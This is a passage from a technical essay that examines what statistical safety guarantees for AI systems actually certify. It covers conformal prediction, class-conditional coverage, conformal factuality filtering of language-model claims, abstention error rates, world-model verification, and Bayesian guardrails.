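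Someone therefore has to choose the groups. Gibbs and colleagues leave this to the practitioner's knowledge of the field and acknowledge that others might reasonably choose differently. The practitioner can't include every group, because each extra function tends to make the prediction sets larger, even when it has nothing to do with the outcome. If there are more functions than calibration examples, the sets contain every possible answer. The theory also requires choosing the groups before seeing the calibration data, though Gibbs and colleagues consider small later adjustments harmless in practice.

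A developer who picks the groups can pick those on which the system already does well. The list of groups is part of the certified event, so a claim of "95% coverage across subgroups" can't be checked without it. A regulator or the affected users may have more right to draw up the list than the developer, who also has to pay for the data.

### Classes that the average hides

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how far coverage can differ between groups in practice. They studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of vision-language models, which label a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. The models are "zero-shot" because nobody trains them on the particular list of labels. The groups are the true classes of the pictures. A user doesn't know the true class, but coverage by class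 is still relevant to safety because it measures, for example, how often the set includes "stop sign" when the picture shows one.

The audit set thresholds at a 90% target on ImageNet photographs and applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 labels. Marginal coverage fell to about 86% for all three families. In each family, 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. With so few drawings per class, some low figures would occur by chance. But Sharma and Dutta found in simulations that if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the lowest of the 1,000 figures would fall below 70% in only 2.5% of tests.

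These failures didn't show up in the average because the models did well on easy pictures. The set contained the true label at least 97% of the time when the model's top guess was correct, but only 65% to 75% of the time when the guess was wrong. The classes with the lowest coverage consisted mostly of drawings the model got wrong.

Drawings don't come from the same source as photographs, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply to this test, and the result alone can't show what marginal coverage permits when its assumptions hold. Sharma and Dutta ran a test without any shift on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 types of car, by calibrating and testing CLIP on pictures from the collection. Marginal coverage was the promised 90%, but coverage for the worst type of car was 18%. CLIP's accuracy on this task was only 64% and varied widely between types of car. The gap in coverage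 was much smaller for OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which recognize these cars more accurately.

Raising the overall target did little for the drawings. At a target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class still had only 31% coverage, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the pictures, so the sets could meet that target and still fail on every picture in one class. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in each class through marginal coverage alone would require a target of 99.99%.

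Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class from about 20% to between 52% and 55% on photographs, but left the worst class at 0% on drawings. The shift had changed which classes were hard, and none of the measurements Sharma and Dutta made on photographs predicted which classes would fail. The methods of Gibbs and colleagues wouldn't solve this either, because they protect against a different mix of the same kinds of input, and the change from photographs to drawings can't be described as a reweighting of the photographs.

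Only labelled drawings improved the worst class much. With 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in total, its coverage rose to about 53%. Sharma and Dutta treat this as a sign of how much data the method needs, but the Beta distribution suggests that most of the remaining shortfall is due to chance in calibration. At a 90% target with 15 examples, the threshold is the highest of the 15 scores. Average coverage is then about 94%, but the lowest of 1,000 such thresholds would typically cover only about 62% of its class. Measuring coverage on the few remaining drawings lowers the minimum further. A figure near 53% is roughly what we'd expect even if the guarantee held for every class, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

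### The reference class problem

Suppose a clinic could achieve exact conditional coverage, so that its ranges were right for 95% of patients with any given age, history and symptoms. Patients with the same record would still differ. If half of them take their tablets regularly and half don't, the range might be right for 99% of those who do and 91% of those who don't. If the clinic recorded who takes the tablets, it could replace the 95% with these two figures, but each would still be an average over people who differ in other ways, such as diet.

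Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups, or reference classes, with different rates, and its probability depends on which group's rate we use. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and applies it to risk scores, such as predictions that a defendant will commit another crime. A score is calibrated within a group if 30% of the members who score 30% have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. Many writers on fairness say that a score calibrated for both Black and white defendants "means the same thing" for each person. Hu objects that every defendant also belongs to groups defined by age, income and so on, where the score may be badly calibrated. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since for any other predictor we can form the group of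 people it gets wrong.

Hu's group resembles the one behind the theorem of Barber and colleagues, which consists of patients with extreme outcomes. If any set of people counts as a group, a guarantee for all groups is a guarantee about individual outcomes, which no amount of calibration data can provide.

Reichenbach's rule, quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, was to use the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". The rule is sensible but doesn't always give an answer. Suppose a harmful request about chemistry arrives in a language the filter handles poorly. The filter misses 0.1% of chemistry requests and 20% of requests in that language, and neither class contains the other. The narrowest class is chemistry requests in that language, but the test data may contain only four of them. A tester can use that class even though its miss rate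 is very uncertain, or use a broader class with a precise rate.

According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects basically all interpretations of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He thinks that at best we could establish that a correct class exists, and we would still have the practical problem of finding it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that there is not really a problem, because different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases and users can choose one calibrated on the sets they care about.

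This reply is mostly right for someone writing a guarantee. A statement about harmful requests in one language is true or false whether or not that language is the "correct" class for a particular request. The reply is less helpful to the person the prediction is about, who usually didn't choose the sets and may care about a different one. That person also can't check a claimed probability for their own case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that we can't directly measure the probability of an individual outcome, because the outcome isn't a repeated event.

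Narrowing the class to a single case doesn't help either, because the probability of failure is then 0 or 1, as it is with a filter that always gives the same answer to the same text.

The phrase "individual guarantee" is accurate only when something remains random after the input is fixed, and the guarantee is about that randomness. Randomized smoothing meets this condition, as does a bound on how often a language model's sampled answers to one fixed prompt are harmful. Conformal prediction does not meet it, even with separate thresholds for each group. For a patient, it guarantees at most that, on average over calibration sets, the method is right for at least 95% of people in a named group that includes the patient.

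## What conformal guarantees on language model outputs certify

A conformal prediction set for a photograph can list every plausible label, because the labels come from a fixed list. But a request for a biography has an unlimited number of acceptable answers, and no program can score them all. Researchers who apply conformal prediction to language models therefore have to choose a different event to certify. Some certify that every statement in an answer has support, and others that at least one of several answers is acceptable. A third group bounds how often a system answers wrongly instead of declining. A reader who sees only "correct with probability 90%" can't tell which of these guarantees is meant.

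### Filtering an answer claim by claim

The best-known method comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They count an answer as correct if a reference, such as a set of Wikipedia pages, entails everything in it. A vaguer answer is therefore safer. If the reference gives Lincoln's birthplace as a farm near Hodgenville, Kentucky, it also supports "Lincoln was born in Kentucky". The method, called conformal factuality, makes an answer vaguer by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong:

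1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score. The most successful one in the paper generates five more answers to the same prompt and checks how many of them agree with the claim.
3. For each of n calibration prompts, someone labels every claim in the answer as supported or unsupported. The developer records the highest score that any unsupported claim received, or the lowest possible score if there are none.
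4. As in split conformal prediction, the threshold is the kth smallest of these n numbers, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new prompt, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

The number recorded in step 3 is the lowest threshold that would have removed every error from that answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the method's score in the same claim-by-claim form. An unsupported claim survives in a new answer only if the new answer's own number is above the threshold, and by the usual argument from ranks, the probability of that is at most α. Therefore

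P_{S,X}[the reference supports every retained claim] ≥ 1 − α,

where S is the labelled calibration data and X is the new prompt. This is the joint form. If the model samples its words at random, the draw includes the sampled answers too.

As with prediction sets, a bad scoring function doesn't break the guarantee. It only forces the system to delete more.

### An example with nine calibration prompts

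Suppose α is 20% and the nine recorded numbers are 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The two zeros come from answers with no unsupported claims. Then k is 8, so the threshold is 0.70. A user then asks for a biography of a little-known astronomer, and the model's answer contains five claims.

| Claim | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| She was an astronomer | 0.95 | yes |
| She worked in Leeds | 0.80 | yes |
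| She discovered two comets | 0.75 | yes |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.60 | no |
| She died in 1940 | 0.40 | no |

If she discovered only one comet, the answer counts as a failure, just as it would if all three retained claims were false. If both removed dates were right, the user has lost two true claims, but the answer can still count as a success.

Another user asks about an obscure chemist. The highest-scoring claim in the answer gets 0.65, which is below the threshold, so the system deletes everything and replies that it doesn't know enough. This counts as a success because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. The proof requires that the empty answer always count as supported, since otherwise some prompts might have no safe threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto allow any definition of support that meets this requirement.

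With nine calibration prompts, the system can meet a 95% target only by deleting every claim for every user, which gives it a success rate of 100%.

Empty answers can also hide a high error rate at ordinary targets. If the system meets its 80% target exactly on 100 prompts and returns nothing for 60 of them, all 20 failures are among the other 40 answers, so half of the non-empty answers contain an unsupported claim.

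### How the filter performed on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used the first 50 prompts from each of three collections: requests for biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. Only about 25% of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. Most of the biographies lost about half their claims, so the improvement didn't come mainly from empty answers. On the other two collections, about 75% of the answers were right before filtering. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims for the Google questions and a tenth for the mathematics problems.

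The 25% figure makes GPT-4 look less accurate than it was, because an answer counts as correct only if every claim in it is correct. If biographies make 20 claims each, and each claim has an independent 93% chance of being right, only about 23% of the biographies will be entirely right. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker event, that at least a chosen fraction of the retained claims (say 70%) are supported, but they found that requiring only this saved few claims from removal.

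To check the guarantee, they split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, calibrated on 25 prompts and measured the success rate on the other 25. The average success rate was very close to the target. An average over random splits mainly tests the code, because for an 80% target it is 21/26, or 80.8%, whatever mistakes the model makes.

The success rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test had only 25 prompts. Under the Beta distribution, calibration alone gives a standard deviation of 7.6 points for an 80% target, and one calibration set in 20 gives a true success rate of 67% or less.

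### Omissions, broken arguments and rewritten text

Deleting claims can make an answer misleading even if every remaining claim is true. If the filter deletes "a jury acquitted him" and keeps "prosecutors charged him with fraud", the answer still counts as a success. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to defining correctness as entailment because that definition can admit incomplete or misleading answers.

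In mathematics, a step may be true but useless without the steps before it. In a proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²", and a reader who sees only "p² is even" can't tell where it came from. Coherent factuality deals with this by representing the answer as a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeping a claim only if everything it depends on is also kept. The certified event is now that all the retained claims are correct and properly grounded in one another.

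Guaranteeing this stronger event means losing more true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that with hand-designed scores, the method removes up to 60% of the true claims when α is below 10%. Training a score to keep as many true claims as possible increased the number kept by up to 141% on one set of problems and 61% on another. The final conformal calibration is the same, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the training succeeded.

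In the last step of conformal factuality, a model joins the claims into prose and can introduce new errors. Mohri and Hashimoto instruct the model not to add or remove claims, and assume that it complies. Their labels apply to the separate claims, so the calibration doesn't account for mistakes made in joining them. They suggest showing users the list of claims alongside the finished text.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid both the deletions and the rewriting. Their system favours complete answers whose claims all score well together, and it can also abstain. Calibration sets how high the combined score must be. The guarantee therefore applies to answers the model wrote, and its probability is over the calibration data, the new prompt and the sampling of the answer. They report more useful biographies and mathematics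 solutions than filtering gave at the same target. But an abstention counts as factual, so this method too can meet its target while giving very little information.

### A set that contains an acceptable answer

The event in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) is almost the opposite. The system samples answers to a prompt one at a time, discards those that are nearly identical or have low estimated quality, and stops when a confidence score for the collected set is high enough. The certified event is that at least one answer in the set is acceptable. Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds with the Learn then Test procedure, which gives a two-level guarantee:

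P_S[ P_X[at least one answer is acceptable, given S] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose each sampled answer to a certain kind of question has an independent 30% chance of being right. A set of seven samples then has about a 92% chance of including a right answer, which meets a 90% target. On average, about five of the seven answers are wrong, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones.

Whether this guarantee is useful depends on who receives the set. In one of the paper's applications, writing chest X-ray reports, a radiologist can read several drafts and pick the one that matches the image. The guarantee offers no protection if a program automatically files the first draft or a patient acts on a wrong one.

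Conformal factuality can always meet its target by deleting more claims, but the system from Quach and colleagues has to find an acceptable answer, and they limit it to 20 samples per prompt. If 20 samples include an acceptable answer for only 85% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can meet a 90% target. Calibration should then approve no setting, and the probability that it wrongly approves one is at most δ.

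They offer a second guarantee, for individual sentences. The system selects the sentences it is most confident about, and the event is that all of them are acceptable. An empty selection satisfies this, as in conformal factuality. If δ is 5% for each guarantee, both hold with probability at least 90% over calibration sets.

Both require independent prompts from one source. Quach and colleagues note that this requirement excludes conversations with several turns, where each prompt depends on the ones before it. A chatbot developer therefore can't apply the guarantee to every message a user sends, even if the calibration prompts came from real conversations.

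### Two error rates for a system that can abstain

In conformal abstention, the system either gives its whole answer or says "I don't know". There are then two error rates to bound. The joint rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, and the conditional rate is the probability that it is wrong given that it answers. They are related by

P[wrong, given an answer] = P[answers and is wrong] / P[answers].

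Suppose a system guarantees a joint rate of at most 5% and answers one question in five. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 200 and may get up to 50 wrong, which is 5% of the questions but 25% of the answers. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of questions answered.

| Share of questions answered | Highest error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
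| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

A developer can even achieve the 5% without any ability to recognize wrong answers. If a model would get 25% of all questions wrong but answers only a random fifth of them, its joint error rate is 5%, yet a user who receives an answer still has a 25% chance of getting a wrong one.

Now suppose the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, which 25% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones pass. It still answers one question in five, but almost 94% of its answers are right, and its joint error rate is 1.25%. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pause and Reflect* that abstention improves accuracy exactly when right answers pass the threshold at a higher rate than wrong ones.

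Their own method bounds the joint rate. It samples several chains of reasoning for one question, gives each a vote weighted by its estimated quality, and abstains if the winning answer's share of the vote is too low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target joint rate of 10%, it abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and got 90.1% of its answers right. The same weighted vote without abstention got 87.4% right, and a simple majority vote got 82.3%. Because the system answered nearly every problem, its conditional error rate of 9.9% was close to the joint rate.

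Gu and colleagues choose the joint rate because a wrong answer is usually much worse than an abstention, which an operator can pass to a human reviewer. The joint rate is the right quantity for an operator who wants to limit wrong answers per thousand questions, but a user who has just received an answer needs the conditional rate.

Xu and colleagues argue that the conditional rate is more useful in practice, because anyone can see whether the system answered. They contrast their approach with the joint bound of Yadkori and colleagues (2024). In their method, the developer first decides what share of questions the system should answer and sets a threshold on an uncertainty score to match. (They write 1 − α for this share, so α is the rate of abstention, not of error.) The conformal argument guarantees this participation rate to within 1/(n + 1). They then combine it with the share of right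 answers that pass the threshold and the model's overall accuracy:

P[right, given an answer] = P[answers, given that it is right] × P[right] / P[answers].

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions, the model gets 400 right, and the developer wants it to answer 30% of questions. Of the 300 questions with uncertainty below the threshold, it gets 240 right. The method gives a lower bound of 79.5% on the accuracy of its answers, just below the observed 80%.

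This bound is weaker than it looks because its derivation treats the accuracy observed on the calibration questions, 40% in the example, as the model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy of the answers is 80%, about four in ten calibration sets produce a bound above 80%. Xu and colleagues found that measured accuracy stayed above their bound at many thresholds on one set of questions, but such a test can't justify treating observed accuracy as true accuracy.

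If the questions are independent, the exact binomial bound is a simple fix. The threshold depends only on the uncertainty scores, so the developer can treat the 300 questions below it as an ordinary test with 60 failures. With 95% confidence over random draws of the calibration set, at least about 76% of the system's answers are right.

The other half of the paper concerns the uncertainty score, for which Xu and colleagues measure how strongly the parts of the network that store factual knowledge change its internal representation while it processes a question. When the change is small, the model is more likely to be guessing. Across six datasets, this score gave the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, but only 75.0% of answers were correct, even though the system could decline to answer.

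### Guarantees for particular topics and prompts

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that when the calibration prompts come from several tasks or groups of users, the success rate for any one task or group may differ greatly from the target. A guarantee for every possible prompt requires further assumptions, for the same reason as with patients.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) worked on two weaknesses of claim filtering, its uneven coverage and its loss of true claims. Their training method, as described by Hittesdorf and colleagues, adjusts the scoring function so that the filter keeps more true claims. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) cite Cherian, Gibbs and Candès on how a single threshold can fit individual prompts badly, and try to correct this by adapting the threshold to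 the prompt.

The researchers had each of three open models generate 300 long answers on each of eight topics, including biographies, cities, inventions and landmarks. GPT-4o labelled the claims. The researchers trained a small neural network on 30% of the answers to predict a suitable threshold for each kind of prompt. They then rescaled the claim scores by the network's prediction, calibrated one threshold for the rescaled scores on another 40% of the answers, and tested it on the remaining 30%. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

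In one experiment with two topics, an ordinary threshold met the target on average but was too strict for inventions and not strict enough for landmarks. The adaptive threshold brought both topics closer to the target, but the theorem still covers only the average over topics. If the network misjudges some kind of prompt, the final calibration compensates by making the threshold stricter for all prompts.

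A developer who knows the topic of each prompt could use Mondrian conformal prediction instead. If it were calibrated on the 210 answers per topic that this design leaves outside the test set, coverage at a 90% target would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The adaptive method is more useful when prompts don't fall into known topics.

The same experiments suggest why filters delete so many true claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared ways of finding false claims using average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over lenient and strict settings. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scoring claims at random achieved 0.19 and the best method achieved 0.36, where 1 is perfect. If most of the claims a filter flags are true, it has to delete many true claims to catch the false ones.

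*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) concerns the other event, that a set of sampled answers contains a correct one. The paper uses the method of Gibbs and colleagues to set a threshold that depends on chosen features of the prompt. It gives the same kind of guarantee, that on average over calibration sets, coverage reaches the target in every group the developer names in advance.

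They tested this on simulated prompts of varying difficulty, using 10,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, with 50 candidate answers per prompt and a target failure rate of 10%. A single threshold failed too often on the hardest prompts and was needlessly cautious on the easiest. The adaptive threshold stayed close to 10% in all ten difficulty groups by accepting lower-scoring candidates for hard prompts. The difficulty of each simulated prompt is known exactly, but in deployment the developer has to estimate it from the prompt.

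Ye and colleagues also give a guarantee for the particular threshold a developer deploys. They lower the permitted failure rate by a margin that shrinks as 1/√n, which ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, that coverage reaches the target. They call this "PAC conditional coverage", where "conditional" means conditional on the calibration set, and the coverage probability still averages over prompts. Neither theorem gives high confidence, after one calibration, that coverage reaches the target in every difficulty group.

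Both versions also need a correct answer among the candidates. Xu and colleagues note that sampling-based methods can't reach a target higher than the share of prompts for which some sample is correct, since no threshold can add an answer the model never produced.

### Filtering answers that draw on retrieved documents

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): they retrieve documents about the user's question and give them to the language model with the prompt. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether conformal factuality helps such systems. They tested open models from 135 million to 117 billion parameters on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from Google searches. They gave each model documents containing the information needed to answer, to separate the effect of filtering from that of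 a bad search.

The usual measure of factuality counts empty answers as correct, so Chen and colleagues added others, including the share of answers with at least one claim left and the factuality of those answers alone. The latter corresponds to the conditional rate for a system that can abstain. If 95% of filtered answers count as factual but only 20% have any content, then 75% of the answers with content are factual.

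They also measured whether an answer contains enough correct information to resolve the user's question. A biography reduced to "she was an astronomer" passes the first two tests but probably not this one. One version of the measure includes only questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient, so that bad original answers don't count against the filter.

Chen and colleagues found that usefulness was low at high factuality targets because many outputs were empty or nearly empty. The filter can't add anything to them. Supplying good documents consistently improved the original answers. On biographies of lesser-known people, a model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the right documents.

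The guarantee also failed when the calibration data came from a different source than the test prompts, or when the researchers introduced distractors, material that can mislead the system. The threshold is a score that no false claim exceeded in most calibration answers. Suppose it is 0.70, and a false claim scores higher than that in 10% of answers about famous people and 35% of answers about obscure people. A developer who calibrates on famous people and serves questions about obscure ones then gets 65% success instead of 90%, and the calibration data would not reveal the difference.

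Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to check whether a passage supports a statement scored claims at least as well as large language models prompted for confidence scores, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. A better score lets filtering keep more true claims, but neither a better score nor the reduced computation protects the guarantee against a change of source.

### Who decides what is supported

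All of these methods need someone or something to label the calibration answers, and those labels define the certified event. If a model labels which claims the reference supports, the guarantee is that, at least 90% of the time, this model would label every retained claim as supported; it does not cover whether the claims are true.

Mohri and Hashimoto state that their theorem holds for any judge, whether a domain expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact checker. For their experiments, they labelled the claims themselves using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the first two as supported. A filtered biography that calls someone "one of the most successful athletes in her country" could therefore count as a success even if others would dispute that description.

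Quach and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge is a good proxy for quality, and suggest that asking real users would be the most reliable option. They also prove that the guarantee still holds when the judge rejects some good answers, as long as it never accepts a bad one, because any set containing an answer it accepts then contains a good answer. An overly strict judge does make the sets larger, because the system keeps sampling after it has found answers that people would accept. For trivia questions, they require an exact match with a reference answer after minor tidying, so the judge's mistakes are mostly rejections of good answers.

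Their judge for single sentences in X-ray reports can err dangerously by accepting a sentence that contradicts the radiologist's report. It accepts a sentence if its word overlap with some sentence in that report, measured by a standard score called ROUGE-L, is at least 0.4. If the radiologist wrote "There is no edema" and the model writes "There is edema", the score is about 0.86, so the judge accepts the model's sentence. Calibrating on more reports wouldn't correct this.

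Chen and colleagues used one small model, gpt-5-nano, to split answers into claims, label the claims and recombine them, and they checked its labels against human ones. The same model wrote the background material for the mathematics problems. If it gets a piece of mathematics wrong, the error could affect both that material and the labels.

We can bound the effect of a lenient judge. By the true standard, an answer fails only if the judge rejects a retained claim or if it accepts them all and at least one is unsupported. So

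P[some retained claim is unsupported] ≤ α + P[the judge accepts every retained claim, but at least one is unsupported].

A judge that seems accurate on single claims can still make the last term large. If each answer keeps ten claims and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of them, with independent mistakes, about 18% of answers contain an error it missed. A 90% guarantee about the judge's verdict then becomes roughly a 72% guarantee that the claims are supported.

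The developer can estimate this term by having people check a fresh random sample of filtered answers that the judge accepted. If they find no unsupported claims in 300 answers, the rate of missed errors is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If a two-level threshold also limits failures by the judge's verdict to 10% at 95% confidence, the overall failure rate is at most 11% at 90% confidence. This bound depends on the checkers' judgment, so the developer should report who they were and what they counted as support.

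## Probability computed inside a model of the world

A developer can have people check a chatbot's answers after the fact. But if an AI system controls a robot or a power grid, harm depends on how the world responds to its actions, and nobody wants to measure the risk by counting accidents. Engineers can instead calculate the probability of harm from a mathematical model of the environment. The random draw is then an event in the model, such as a person stepping into the road.

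*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for advanced AI. It argues that test results apply only if deployment resembles the tests, and that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

### World model, specification and verifier

Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of such distributions.
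- The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. The number could be the probability that a robot injures someone within an hour.
- The verifier is an algorithm that calculates or bounds this number. The system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

One proposed example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the system must verify that the risk from each order is below a conservative limit.

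Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by the safety they would provide. For world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is near the top. For verifiers, ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a proven bound on the probability of failure is near the top. The rankings are separate, so a flawless proof can be based on an unreliable simulator.

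Suppose a verifier establishes that "harm has probability below 10⁻⁶ under the model". In symbols, for a policy π and a model m,

P_m[harm occurs within the time limit, given π] < 10⁻⁶.

The probability is over events in the modelled world and any random choices that the policy makes. The model, its starting state and the time limit stay fixed. The verifier can calculate the probability exactly or estimate it by simulating the model many times, but neither method tests whether the model is right. An exact calculation uses no data sample, so it has no δ. With simulation, δ is the chance that the simulated runs are misleading, and about three million runs without harm would support the claim at 95% confidence.

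### A delivery robot with four states

A Markov decision process is a simple kind of world model. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a model of a warehouse delivery robot might advance one second at a time. Each run ends with either a delivery or a collision, which is the unsafe state.

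| Current state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | Drive | Delivered 10%, person near 1%, aisle clear 89% |
| Person near | Stop | Collision 0.001%, aisle clear 99.999% |
| Person near | Slow down | Collision 0.1%, aisle clear 99.9% |

Consider a policy that always stops when a person is near. Let h be the probability of an eventual collision from a clear aisle, and k the same probability when a person is near. Each equals the average of the probabilities one second later:

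h = 0.01k + 0.89h
k = 0.00001 + 0.99999h

The first equation gives k = 11h. Substituting this into the second gives h = 0.00001/10.00001, which is just under 10⁻⁶. The engineer can therefore claim that, under the model, the probability that a delivery causes a collision is below one in a million.

The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time. If a change affects how often a person appears or how soon the robot delivers, the probability that the aisle stays clear is adjusted so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

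| Change | Collisions per million deliveries |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A stop ends in a collision 0.002% of the time | 2 |
| A person comes near in 2% of seconds | 2 |
| The robot delivers in 5% of seconds | 2 |
| The robot slows down instead of stopping 1% of the time | 2 |
| The robot always slows down | 100 |

In the second row, a transition probability changes by a thousandth of a percentage point, which doubles the result and makes the claim false. Two models that differ only in this number predict almost every stop equally well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, partly because errors in a model can lead to unsafe decisions.

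By the rule of three, the engineer needs about 300,000 stops without a collision to support the 0.001% figure with test data at 95% confidence. With 3,000 collision-free stops, the engineer can show only that the figure is at most 0.1%, and the bound for a delivery rises to one in 10,000. Using test data also adds a δ to the claim again, for the selection of the test stops.

### Chance in the model and uncertainty about it

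A model's probabilities describe chance events whose outcomes would vary from run to run even if the model were perfect. This randomness is different from uncertainty about whether the model is correct, although the two can produce the same average.

Suppose 1% of deliveries take place on a wet floor, where 1% of stops end in a collision. The average probability of a collision rises to about 11 in a million. Now suppose the floor is always dry, but the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance of a design fault that makes 1% of stops fail in every robot. Her average is also about 11 in a million, so in both cases she expects 0.11 collisions over 10,000 deliveries.

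With wet floors, the chance of at least one collision in those 10,000 deliveries is about 10%. With the possible design fault, it is only about 2%, but if the fault exists, there will be about ten collisions. Over more deliveries, the variation from wet floors averages out, but the uncertainty about the fault remains, just as adding users doesn't average out an unlucky calibration. The engineer's 1% for the fault is a degree of belief, and another engineer with the same data could reasonably choose a different number.

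Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to combine the two. If we believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most η in each step (they write ε), then a policy proven safe in the model is safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is one in a million per second and the robot runs for 1,000 seconds, this lower bound is 99.9%. The allowance for model error is then 0.1%, a thousand times the 10⁻⁶ that the engineer calculated for a delivery. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would require an η of about 10⁻⁹, and showing that by observation at 95% confidence would take about 95 years without an error.

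### The cautious choice among plausible theories

A system can keep many models of the world and act on a pessimistic one instead of relying on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which member is correct, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. The average prediction is not a safe bound, because the correct member may be in the minority.

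Some theories fit the data better than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability, which is its prior updated with the observations. A guardrail, a program that can veto an AI system's actions, then looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Suppose three theories remain, and the AI system proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
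|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.74%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would permit the action if it used this average. The cautious rule for independent data uses the theory with the largest product, B, which puts the risk at 5%, so under that rule the guardrail would block the action.

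If C is the true theory, 5% is still too low. The theorem for independent data shows that such errors eventually stop. It assumes a finite or countable list of distinct theories, a prior above zero for the true one, and observations drawn independently from the true theory. Under these assumptions, with probability one over the infinite sequence of observations, there is a time N after which the cautious rule never understates the true probability of harm in any context.

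The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior probability. Any other theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. But N depends on the data, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether N has passed. This result therefore has no 1 − δ and doesn't certify any particular decision.

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because the reciprocal of this posterior can't rise on average when the true theory generates the data. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

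The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still plausible enough and use the most pessimistic one. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. Here α is a cutoff, not a failure rate, and the theorem requires it to be below δ times the true theory's prior. Suppose C is true, its prior was 5%, and δ is 5%. Then α has to be below 0.25%, and the guardrail keeps all three theories and correctly puts the risk at 20%. With α at 5%, it would drop C and put the risk at 5%.

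### What 1 − δ covers in the Bayesian bound

In the dependent case, the guarantee is:

for every theory τ that meets the condition on the prior: P_Z[at every time and in every context, the harm probability under τ is at most the bound] ≥ 1 − δ.

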